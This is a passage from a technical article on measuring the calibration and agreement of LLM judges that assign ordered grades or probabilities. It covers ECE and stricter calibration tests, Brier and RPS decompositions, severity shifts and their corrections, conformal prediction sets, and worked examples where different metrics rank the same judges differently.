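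Developers can use a similar score to teach a model which of a fixed set of confidence levels to state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then complete the phrase "Confidence:" with a number from 0 to 100. They read the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each number $i$ and calculate what they call the tokenized Brier score:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

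Here $N$ is 100, and $y$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if wrong. The loss is the average Brier score of the confidence levels the model might state, weighted by how likely it is to state each one. Training needs only the correctness of each answer, so nobody has to decide what the right confidence would have been.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 66.7%, the model should always output 67. Each level's expected penalty is its squared distance from the true chance plus a constant. The loss is a weighted average of these penalties, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the level with the smallest penalty.

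The same argument applies to any set of labels if the developer assigns a number to each. But when buckets have unequal widths, the best choice may not be the bucket that contains the true chance. If the buckets are 0 to 5% and 5 to 20%, with midpoints of 2.5% and 12.5%, a model that has a 7% chance of being correct should choose "0 to 5%", because 7% is closer to 2.5% than to 12.5%.

The theorem identifies the best response but does not guarantee that training will reach it. It also provides no way to express doubt about the probability. A model that is equally likely to say 60 or 80 has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always says 70, so training discourages it from varying its answers.

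Li and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on five datasets. Average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen's error hardly changed on a set of school mathematics problems.

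Li and colleagues also asked the trained models to state their confidence as high, medium or low. These words had no assigned probabilities, so the researchers could not calculate calibration error and tested only whether correct answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. On their measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained Llama model scored 0.65 with words and 0.67 with numbers, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 before training. Words separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as numbers did, but someone who reads "high confidence" doesn't know whether to expect 70% or 95% of such answers to be correct.

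## Calibration for ordered categories

The calibration errors reported so far compare one stated probability with one yes/no result. A judge that spreads its probability over five grades makes several statements at once, and some can be right while others are wrong.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), checks only the probability of the most likely category. Evaluators calculate it in four steps:

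1. For each item, record the judge's most likely category and its probability, called the confidence.
2. Sort the items into bins by confidence, such as 50 to 60% and 60 to 70%.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of items whose most likely category was correct.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items.

With $n_b$ of the $N$ items in bin $b$, *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the formula as:

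$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a judge is 65% confident about 60 essays and gets 33 of them right (55%), and is 85% confident about 40 others and gets 32 right (80%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The order of the categories does not affect this. A judge that gives an essay 60% for grade 4 and 40% for grade 3 has the same confidence as one that gives it 60% for grade 4 and 40% for grade 1. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) adjusts the confidence for category order, using weights that fall with distance from the chosen category (1/2 for its neighbors, 1/3 for the next ones out). The adjusted figure may be a better guide to how far off an answer is, but it no longer estimates how often the exact category is correct, so ECE is not a suitable test of it.

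ECE can also be zero when most of the stated probabilities are wrong. In an example from Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, a forecaster gives the same three probabilities every time. Applied to 100 essays with grades from 1 to 3, the figures are:

| | Judge's probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Grade 2 | 30% | 50% |
| Grade 3 | 30% | 10% |
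| Grade 2 or lower | 70% | 90% |

The judge's most likely category is grade 1, which occurs exactly as often as the judge predicts, so ECE is 0. But the judge is miscalibrated at the cut point between grades 2 and 3. If grade 3 meant high risk, the judge would overstate the probability of high risk threefold.

### Stricter tests

Several stricter definitions cover the probabilities that ECE leaves out:

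- Calibration for every category. Whenever the judge gives a category some probability, the category occurs that often.
- Calibration at every cut point. When the judge gives 30% to "grade 2 or lower", that holds 30% of the time, and the same goes for every other probability and cut point.
- Full calibration. Among items with the same complete distribution, every category occurs as often as the distribution states.

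(The names vary confusingly. Resin and colleagues call the last two "threshold calibration" and "auto-calibration", and they found other papers using "top-label calibration" in two different senses.)

Full calibration implies the other two, but a judge can be calibrated for every category and still fail at a cut point. Resin and colleagues construct a case with four categories. Here each row covers a quarter of the essays, and the last two columns apply the example to a pass mark between grades 2 and 3:

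| Stated for grades 1, 2, 3, 4 | Observed | "2 or lower", stated | "2 or lower", observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40%, 10%, 40%, 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 20%, 40%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 10%, 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 20%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 40% | 50% |

Grades that the judge gives 40% occur 40% of the time, and those it gives 20% occur 20% of the time on average. ECE is also 0. But the judge's probabilities don't help predict whether an essay passes, because half the essays fail whether it gives them a 40% or 60% chance of failing. This can't happen with three categories, because each cut point then separates a single category from the rest.

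Passing at every cut point does not guarantee full calibration either. In another of their examples, a forecast gives three categories probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, but they occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The forecast still passes because a second forecast also gives 75% to "category 2 or lower" and errs in the opposite direction, so the two errors cancel.

For grades and risk ratings, it is probably best to test calibration at the cut points, because people act on thresholds and the test uses only the order of the categories. Resin and colleagues show that renumbering the categories from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 5 cannot change the result, whereas it can change a weighted kappa. Full calibration is very hard to check, because few items share the same complete distribution.

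*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) suggests one calibration plot per cut point, or four plots for a five-point scale. Each plot shows the stated probability against the observed frequency, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. In the paper's example, bar charts of category frequencies showed nothing wrong with a model, but the cut-point plots showed that its probabilities were too cautious. To get a number, an evaluator can apply the ECE formula at each cut point, using the probability of "category $k$ or lower" in place of the confidence.

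### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins can determine whether ECE shows a calibration error. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers with 72% confidence and gets 82 right, and gives another 100 with 78% confidence and gets 68 right. In a single bin from 70 to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is 0. If the evaluator splits the bin at 75%, ECE is 0.10.

Narrower bins contain fewer answers, so random variation adds more to ECE. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten answers with 70% confidence, often 6 or 8 of them will be correct. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.11, although the true error is zero, and with 100 answers it is still about 0.04. A model tested on fewer items will therefore tend to look worse calibrated. To see how much of an ECE could be due to chance, an evaluator can simulate outcomes from the judge's own probabilities many times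 and calculate ECE for each set.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics, with about ten new ones appearing each year. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that no method can estimate expected calibration error (ECE) with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. They propose rankECE, which compares items with neighboring predicted probabilities instead of sorting them into bins, and found that it approximates the true ECE better than binned estimates do.

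A better estimate would still not show whether the forecasts are useful, because a judge that always states the overall frequency of each category passes every test above.

### Splitting a proper score

A proper score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell items apart, and an evaluator can separate the two. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate the result as:

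$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{calibration error}$$

To calculate the parts for a yes/no event, group the items by stated probability. If the event occurs with frequency $\bar{o}$ overall and $\bar{o}_g$ in group $g$, where the stated probability is $p_g$, then:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}), \quad \text{resolution} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(\bar{o}_g-\bar{o})^2, \quad \text{calibration error} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(p_g-\bar{o}_g)^2$$

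The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes. Resolution is higher when the judge's probabilities separate items where the event is common from items where it is rare. RPS averages the Brier scores at the cut points, so the same decomposition applies at each cut point.

Take the 100 essays from the first table, and add 100 to which the judge gives 10%, 20% and 70%, all three of them correct. ECE is still 0 for the whole set, but the split finds the fault:

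| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 or lower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.188 | 0.240 | 0.214 |
| Resolution | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Score (uncertainty − resolution + calibration error) | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.168 |

The average score in the last row is the judge's RPS. A judge that always gave the overall frequencies (25%, 35% and 40%) would have no calibration error and no resolution, so its RPS would be 0.214. The miscalibrated judge is clearly more useful than that one. Correcting its probabilities at the second cut point would improve its RPS by 0.010, and to improve further it would have to distinguish better between the essays.

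The split is exact only when all items in a group have the same stated probability, so the parts no longer add up exactly if an evaluator groups similar probabilities into bins. Prati and Johari avoid bins by using isotonic regression to fit a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. In small samples, random variation inflates both the resolution and the calibration error. The split also shares the cut-point test's weakness that errors in different forecasts can cancel within a group.

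### Harsh and lenient judges

A judge that gives only a category states no probabilities, so none of these tests apply. An evaluator can still check whether the judge uses the scale as the reference does. A common fault is a level shift, where the judge is consistently harsher or more lenient than the reference.

Level shifts are much larger in LLM judges than in people. On essays in English, Sunkavalli found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among LLM judges as among trained human raters. Severity also changed with all five model upgrades in the study, by up to 133 points on a 1000-point scale. A school that switched versions between two terms could mistake the change for a rise or fall in the quality of its pupils' writing. Having each new version score the same 20 essays as the old one was enough to detect four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest would have required about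 100 essays.

Comparing average grades measures severity only if the judges grade the same items. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can separate the severity of the judge from the quality of the items. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study how LLMs rate hateful comments on social media. The model describes the choice between two neighboring answers, $k-1$ and $k$:

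$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is how much hatefulness question $i$ requires, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to answer $k$. A severe rater needs more evidence before choosing a higher answer.

Sachdeva and Boudol had 33 models answer ten questions about each of 70 comments. They reached one model by two routes and counted it as two raters, for a total of 34. They fixed the comment and question values at those from an earlier study with 11,143 human raters. The nine models they examined closely were all less severe than the median human, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three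 times GPT-5.4's. Across the 34 raters, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

But a single severity figure doesn't fully describe a judge. In 30 of the 90 model-question combinations, severity differed significantly from what the model's overall figure predicted. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally more reluctant than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. The reversal cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer by 46%.

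### Too few categories

Some judges use only part of the scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. When Llama 3.3 70B rated how negative campaign advertisements were, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, spreads the scores out, but this helped less with the larger Llama model, which put nearly all its probability on one grade.

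Counting how often a judge uses each category will reveal the most obvious calibration problems. But a judge can use every category and still apply them differently from people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found this with 17 open-weight judges that rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5.

The thresholds in a Rasch model provide a closer check, because they should rise from one answer to the next. If the threshold for moving from "disagree" to "neither" is higher than the one for moving from "neither" to "agree", then "neither" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. When nine models rated 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds, mainly on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

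The problem was hard to see in the agreement metrics. On the question about violence, the models' average QWK with the median human answer was 0.87. The problem may come more from the question than from the models, since a comment either calls for violence or doesn't. Human raters had similar trouble with the question, and the dataset's creators had already merged its five answers into two.

### Correcting a shift

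The simplest correction is to add the average gap between the human grades and the judge's grades to each of the judge's grades. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can remove. But adding the same amount to every grade works badly if the judge is harsh only in the middle of the scale, and it can push grades past the top.

Quantile matching avoids both problems by matching positions in the two distributions of grades. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write the corrected grade for a judge's grade $j$ as:

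$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

$F_J(j)$ is the share of items that the judge grades $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}$ maps that share to the corresponding human grade. If the judge grades 40% of the essays 2 or lower and people grade 40% of them 3 or lower, a 2 from the judge becomes a 3.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods on four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five datasets. Fourteen of the methods brought the judges' grades significantly closer to the human grades, and quantile matching ranked first overall. However, one of their measures, the earth mover's distance, favored quantile matching because the method is designed to minimize that distance. The earth mover's distance adds up the gaps between two sets of cumulative shares over all cut points, so a uniform shift of one grade has a distance of 1.

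None of these corrections makes a judge better at telling items apart. The median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 both before and after correction. If a judge gives a good essay and a mediocre one the same grade, quantile matching will give them the same corrected grade. The corrected grades also have the full spread of the human grades, which favors QWK over squared error.

Raters can still disagree substantially about individual items after adjustment for differences in severity. Cong and colleagues used Rasch models to estimate the quality of 1,600 summaries, once from human ratings and once from LLM ratings. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, but the correlation rose to 0.69 when they used only expert human raters and the larger LLMs.

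### Correcting probabilities

Judges that give probabilities can also have level shifts, and they are often far too confident. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) had four small open-weight models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews and the sentiment of video transcripts. The most likely category had an average probability of 92 to 96%. The main model's most likely category was right on 66 to 75% of the reviews, depending on the type of product, and on 32% of the transcripts. On two of the three types of product, that model's log score was above 2.0, which is worse than the 1.6 it would have got by giving all five star ratings the same probability.

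A common way to reduce overconfidence is to blend the model's probabilities with the overall frequencies of the categories, but this can't correct a level shift. If a model puts all its probability on 3 stars for reviews that usually have 4, no blend will give 4 stars more than its overall frequency.

Wang and colleagues' method, CORDIAL, can move probability to neighboring categories. Its five adjustable numbers control the model's overconfidence, the shift along the scale, the stretching or compression of the scale, the concentration of the result, and the weight given to the model relative to the overall category frequencies. With only 20 labeled reviews of digital music, CORDIAL improved the main model's log score from 1.34 to 0.47. Reducing overconfidence alone improved it to 0.69. More flexible methods that ignore the order of the categories needed 500 to 2,000 labels to overtake CORDIAL.

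### Sets of adjacent categories

Evaluators can also turn a judge's probabilities into a set of categories, such as "grade 3 or 4", that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction, which can widen numerical ranges, works here too. But methods designed for unordered labels may return sets with gaps, such as "low or high risk". Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, avoid this by using RPS:

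1. For $n$ items with known labels, calculate the RPS of the model's forecast.
2. Set the threshold as for numerical ranges, which for 90% coverage means the score in position $0.9(n+1)$.
3. For a new item, calculate what the RPS would be if each category in turn were correct.
4. Put every category whose score does not exceed the threshold into the set.

In one of their examples, the forecast for categories 1 to 5 is 9%, 12%, 40%, 4% and 35%. Step 3 gives scores of 0.432, 0.227, 0.082, 0.137 and 0.212. With a threshold of 0.22, the set is categories 3, 4 and 5.

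The set never has a gap because the RPS falls as the supposed correct category moves up to the forecast's median category, and never decreases after that. Moving the supposed correct category from $k$ to $k+1$ changes the RPS by $(2P_k-1)/(K-1)$, where $P_k$ is the probability of category $k$ or lower. This change is negative when $P_k$ is below one half and positive when it is above.

Another method starts from the most probable category and repeatedly adds the more probable neighbor. For the same forecast, its three-category set would be 1, 2 and 3, which omits category 5 despite its 35% probability. Under the forecast, the correct category would be an average of 0.74 categories outside that set (counting zero when it is inside), compared with 0.30 for the set from 3 to 5. On images and tabular data, Haas and colleagues found that the RPS sets tended to miss by less, although a method that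 grows sets from the most probable category often produced smaller ones.

As with numerical ranges, the 90% guarantee applies only to average coverage, which can hide poor coverage of a rare category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are at high risk. If the sets contain the correct category for 893 of the other 950 patients but for only 7 of those 50, coverage is 90% overall but 14% for high-risk patients. This can easily happen because the common categories largely determine the threshold. A model that has seen few high-risk patients may also give that category little probability, which pushes its RPS above the threshold.

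An evaluator can guarantee 90% coverage for each category by setting a separate threshold from items whose correct label is that category. This requires at least nine labeled items per category, and many more for a stable threshold. Separate thresholds can bring gaps back into the sets, but filling the gaps only adds categories, so it cannot reduce coverage. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about the data.

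## One set of judgments ranked by different metrics

Two metrics can rank two models differently even when computed from the same answers, as coverage and the interval score did for two GPT models in *QuantSightBench*. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how this happens with ordered categories.

### Two models and 100 cases

Suppose that 100 cases have a known risk level, and that two models each assign a level to every case:

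| True level | A: low | A: medium | A: high | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (20) | 8 | 12 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium (60) | 3 | 54 | 3 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| High (20) | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 11 | 78 | 11 | 35 | 30 | 35 |

Model A answers "medium" most of the time, while Model B answers "low" or "high" far more often than those categories occur. A gets 70 cases right and B gets 58. Neither ever confuses low with high, so every error is off by one category.

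| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.70 | 0.58 | A |
| Average error, in categories | 0.30 | 0.42 | A |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.857 | 0.703 | A |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.385 | 0.382 | Nearly tied |
| Linear kappa | 0.436 | 0.488 | B |
| QWK | 0.516 | 0.618 | B |
| Rank correlation | 0.539 | 0.643 | B |

QWK often departs from Cohen's kappa because one model makes more serious mistakes. That can't be the reason here, because a one-category error has a weight of 1 under all three kinds of kappa. The observed disagreement is therefore always 30 for A and 42 for B, and only the disagreement expected by chance changes:

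| | Observed | Expected, Cohen | Expected, linear | Expected, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 48.8 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| Model B | 42 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 110.0 |

QWK is 1 − 30/62 = 0.516 for A and 1 − 42/110 = 0.618 for B. If B had assigned its 35 "low" and 35 "high" answers at random, it would have put 14 cases at the wrong end of the scale on average, compared with 4.4 for A. B has the higher QWK because the metric measures improvement over random assignment, and B avoided those 14 errors.

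B deserves some of that credit because it labels 17 of the 20 low cases and 17 of the 20 high cases correctly, while A labels only 8 of each correctly. The tradeoff is that B also labels 36 of the 60 medium cases as low or high.

Exact agreement is a poor measure of how well B tells the cases apart. A model that answered "medium" every time would get 60 cases right with an average error of 0.40, so it would beat B on the two simplest metrics, but all three of its kappas would be 0.

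If someone acts only on high-risk cases, A misses 12 of them and raises 3 false alarms, while B misses 3 and raises 18. B is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.7 times (15/9) as bad as a false alarm.

### The same answers as probabilities

To score the two models with RPS, where lower is better, an evaluator has to turn each answer into a probability distribution. The simplest way is to assign each answer a probability of 100%. RPS is then half the average error, or 0.150 for A and 0.210 for B. A forecaster who always quoted the base rates of 20%, 60% and 20% would score 0.160, which is barely worse than A and clearly better than B.

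But neither model deserves to be treated as certain. Of the 11 cases that A calls low, 8 are low and 3 are medium, so a fairer reading of A's "low" is 73% low and 27% medium. Replacing every answer by the true frequencies behind it gives these forecasts for low, medium and high:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 73%, 27%, 0% | 49%, 51%, 0% |
| "Medium" | 15%, 69%, 15% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
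| "High" | 0%, 27%, 73% | 0%, 51%, 49% |

At the cut point between low and the rest, a group of $n$ cases adds $np(1-p)$ to the total penalty, where $p$ is the share of them that are low. For A, the cases it labels low add 2.18, medium 10.15 and high nothing, for a total of 12.34 over 100 cases. For B, the total is 8.74 + 2.70 = 11.44. The cut point below high gives the same totals because both tables are symmetric. RPS is therefore 0.123 for A and 0.114 for B, which now puts B ahead.

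Splitting the original scores, as in the section on calibration, shows where the change comes from:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Resolution | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| Calibration error, answers treated as certain | 0.027 | 0.096 |
| RPS (uncertainty − resolution + calibration error) | 0.150 | 0.210 |

B separates the cases better, but its answers are much too extreme if people take them literally. An evaluator with labeled cases can correct B's calibration error. No similar correction can raise A's resolution, because A answered "medium" for 24 of the 40 low and high cases.

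After this correction, B leads A by a wide margin on the log score (0.677 to 0.777) but only slightly on the Brier score (0.452 to 0.457), which ignores the order of the categories. A is still the better choice for someone who needs the single most likely level. More than half of the cases that B labels low are in fact medium, and the same is true of those it labels high, so the best guess from B's answers is always "medium", which is right 60% of the time. A's answers are right 70% of the time without any adjustment.

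The corrected scores make both models look slightly better than they are because the frequencies come from the same 100 cases. In practice the evaluator would estimate the frequencies from separate cases, and 11 cases that A rated "low" would give only a rough estimate.

### Leaving out ties

Similar reversals occur among real judges, although the cause is sometimes a difference in which items each metric counts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth of 21 judges on MT-Bench by exact match, at 0.843, but only thirteenth by Cohen's kappa, at 0.440. Llama 3.3 70B is just behind it on exact match, at 0.841, but ranks fifth by kappa, at 0.465. (MT-Bench verdicts are choices between two answers, not grades.)

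Chance agreement of about one third, the paper's explanation for the gap between exact match and kappa, accounts for only part of it. Correcting the exact match of 0.843 for that much chance agreement gives (0.843 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.76, well above the kappa of 0.44. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because exact match leaves out every pair that people called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to cover all pairs. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.44 requires agreement on about 63% of all pairs. On that estimate, leaving out ties accounts for roughly half of the 40-point gap, and the correction for chance accounts for the other half.

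The paper doesn't report agreement with ties included, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If people called 22% of the pairs ties, and Claude Sonnet 4 called none and chose each side equally often, it would match 0.78 × 0.843 = 66% of all pairs, with 39% expected by chance. Its kappa would be 0.44, and Krippendorff's alpha for unordered categories would be 0.42. These match the published values of 0.440 and 0.423, so Claude Sonnet 4 probably declared hardly any ties.

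For Llama, the same calculation suggests that it declared a tie on about 3% of pairs and was right about half the time. That would be enough to put it ahead on kappa, because the MT-Bench kappas are close together, with only 0.025 between fifth place and thirteenth.

Claude Sonnet 4's rank hardly depends on the metric on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels include no ties. It is ninth by exact match (0.817) and eighth by kappa (0.633), and that kappa is almost exactly what its exact match would give if chance agreement were one half. But ties in the labels can't explain every gap between the two metrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest exact match on JudgeBench, 0.964, which should give a kappa of about 0.93 at the same chance agreement. The paper reports 0.841, which puts Gemini behind Claude Opus 4.6.

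Changing the benchmark can matter more than changing the metric. By kappa alone, Llama falls from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Exact agreement against QWK

Graded judgments also produce reversals, and some are large. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, had seven LLMs assign an urgency level from 1 to 5 to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. They compared the levels with those that physicians had given when the patients arrived. A negative gap in the last column means that the model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did:

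| Model | QWK | Exact agreement | Average gap, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

(These figures come from the paper's table of results. The abstract instead puts Claude Sonnet 4 level with DeepSeek, at a QWK of about 0.467 and an accuracy of 61.7%.)

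DeepSeek leads on both metrics. Gemini nearly ties it on QWK but matched the physicians on 16 fewer patients per hundred. Gemini also beats Claude on QWK but trails it on exact agreement. GPT-5 Instant is last on QWK and fourth on exact agreement, but has the smallest average gap. Since its average level was nearly right, its low QWK probably means that its levels were only weakly related to which patients the physicians considered urgent.

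The models' samples differ slightly because Nedos and colleagues dropped invalid answers, but this doesn't explain the reversal between Gemini and Claude. If the dropped answers count as wrong, Claude still leads on exact agreement, 46% to 43%. On the patients for whom Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all gave valid answers, Gemini still leads Claude on QWK by 0.059.

The published results don't include agreement tables for the urgency levels. Without them, a reader can't tell whether Gemini made fewer serious mistakes than Claude or merely used more of the scale, as Model B did, and the difference is important for a hospital.

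A comparison of rubric judges, which apply written criteria one by one, shows that the metric can also decide whether a model looks better than a person. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested LLM judges against "decision models", which return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no text. One of these, Jev, can report either its most likely level or its average level, rounded. Here are the results on two sets of chatbot conversations, which people had rated mostly on three-level scales:

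| | Single replies: exact | Single replies: QWK | Whole dialogues: exact | Whole dialogues: QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely level | 56.2% | 0.42 | 48.6% | 0.34 |
| Jev, rounded average | 66.7% | 0.50 | 51.6% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.7% | 0.37 | 46.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.6% | 0.39 | 56.9% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5% | 0.39 | 46.9% | 0.36 |
| One human rater | 63.8% | 0.36 | 64.9% | 0.29 |

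On single replies, Jev's most likely level has lower exact agreement than all three LLM judges but a higher QWK. The sample has only 75 replies, and none of the differences in exact agreement is statistically significant. On whole dialogues, Gemini has the highest exact agreement among the models, and Jev's rounded average has the highest QWK.

On whole dialogues, the human rater has the highest exact agreement in the table but is tied for the lowest QWK, so a report could describe Gemini as worse than a person on exact agreement or better on QWK. One likely reason is that on some criteria, such as fluency, most labels are at the top of the scale, where matches add little to QWK. The comparison between the rater and the models is also uneven, because Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater with the average of the others, which contains one fewer rating than the label used for the models.

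### When a constant answer wins

Model B lost to a constant "medium", and much the same happens in real data. One of the datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used is HelpSteer2, in which people rated chatbot replies on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A rule that always gives the most common grade for each quality matches 60.0% of the labels. The three LLM judges and both versions of Jev match between 39% and 55%, so exact agreement ranks all five below the rule, which ignores the replies. Their QWK is between 0.29 and 0.34, while the rule's is 0.

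Another dataset contains answers to questions from the public, written by either ChatGPT or Reddit users. A rule based only on which of the two wrote the answer matches 68.1% of the labels, and no judge in the study differed significantly from it on exact agreement. The rule's QWK is 0.28, while those of the three LLM judges are between 0.43 and 0.51.

These cases might suggest that chance-corrected agreement always exposes a constant answer, but it doesn't. In Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, two open-weight models graded the fluency of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The median expert grade was 5 for 86% of the summaries:

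| | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 13% | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 25% | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| Always 5 | 86% | Just below 0 | Undefined |

Kendall's tau compares two orderings one pair of items at a time, and is positive when most pairs are in the same order. The constant answer scores higher than both models on exact agreement and even on alpha, which is lower for the models because they were far too harsh. Only tau shows that both models could tell more fluent summaries from less fluent ones, though only modestly well. Some of the harshness may have come from the instructions, which were to penalize capitalization errors, when all the summaries were in lower case.

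### Right order, wrong level

A simple correction can change the rank of a judge that puts items in roughly the right order but at the wrong level. On essays by English learners, graded from 1 to 5 on six traits, Jev's most likely level matched only 13.4% of the labels, while two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. But Jev's average rank correlation with the human grades was 0.481, close to the raters' correlation of 0.483 with each other. This comparison somewhat favors Jev, because its grades were compared with the average of two raters. Raising all of Jev's grades by one level increased its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) from 0.15 to 0.34.

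The same correction changes which judge looks best. Before it, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 29.8% of the labels, while the Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, matched 51.0%. After every grade was raised one level, Gemini matched 59.6%. The shift made the Decider's grades worse because they were already at about the right level. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the shift after seeing the results, so 59.6% is optimistic, but the reversal is large enough that a shift estimated from other essays would probably produce it too.

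Even the way labels are rounded can change the order. Nearly half of the essay labels fell midway between two grades, and the researchers rounded them up. Exact agreement with the labels was then 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 13.4% for Jev's most likely level. Rounding down would have reversed the order, with 28.6% for Luna and 29.1% for Jev. The gaps between the judges are too small to matter, but rounding down would have roughly doubled exact agreement for both without any change in their judgments.

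Combining several judges can improve the order while making the level worse. The false-solution test by Yeadon and colleagues is an example. Here is how the average mark of all five models (the "committee") did against the two most accurate individual models:

| | Rank correlation | QWK | Average error, share of available marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of five | 0.772 | 0.758 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.744 | 0.817 | 22% |
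| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.719 | 0.804 | 25% |

The committee ranks the answers better than any single model, probably because averaging cancels some of the models' individual errors. But the other three models relied on the false solution more heavily and had average errors of 37 to 38%. Many of their errors came from giving correct answers too few marks, and averaging can't cancel errors that the models share.

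Haldar and colleagues found a similar but smaller disagreement between the metrics when their two models graded the coherence of the summaries. Gemma 3 had the higher Kendall's tau (0.432 to 0.418), but Qwen 3.5 had the higher alpha (0.557 to 0.516). The relevance grades showed the same pattern. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because the researchers calculated tau from each model's unrounded average grades and alpha from the rounded ones.

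## Choosing a metric and reporting it

If the metric can decide which of two models looks better, an evaluator should choose it for reasons that don't depend on the results. Four questions usually settle the choice:

1. What kind of answer does the model give?
2. Is the reference label an opinion or an outcome?
3. What will someone do with the answer?
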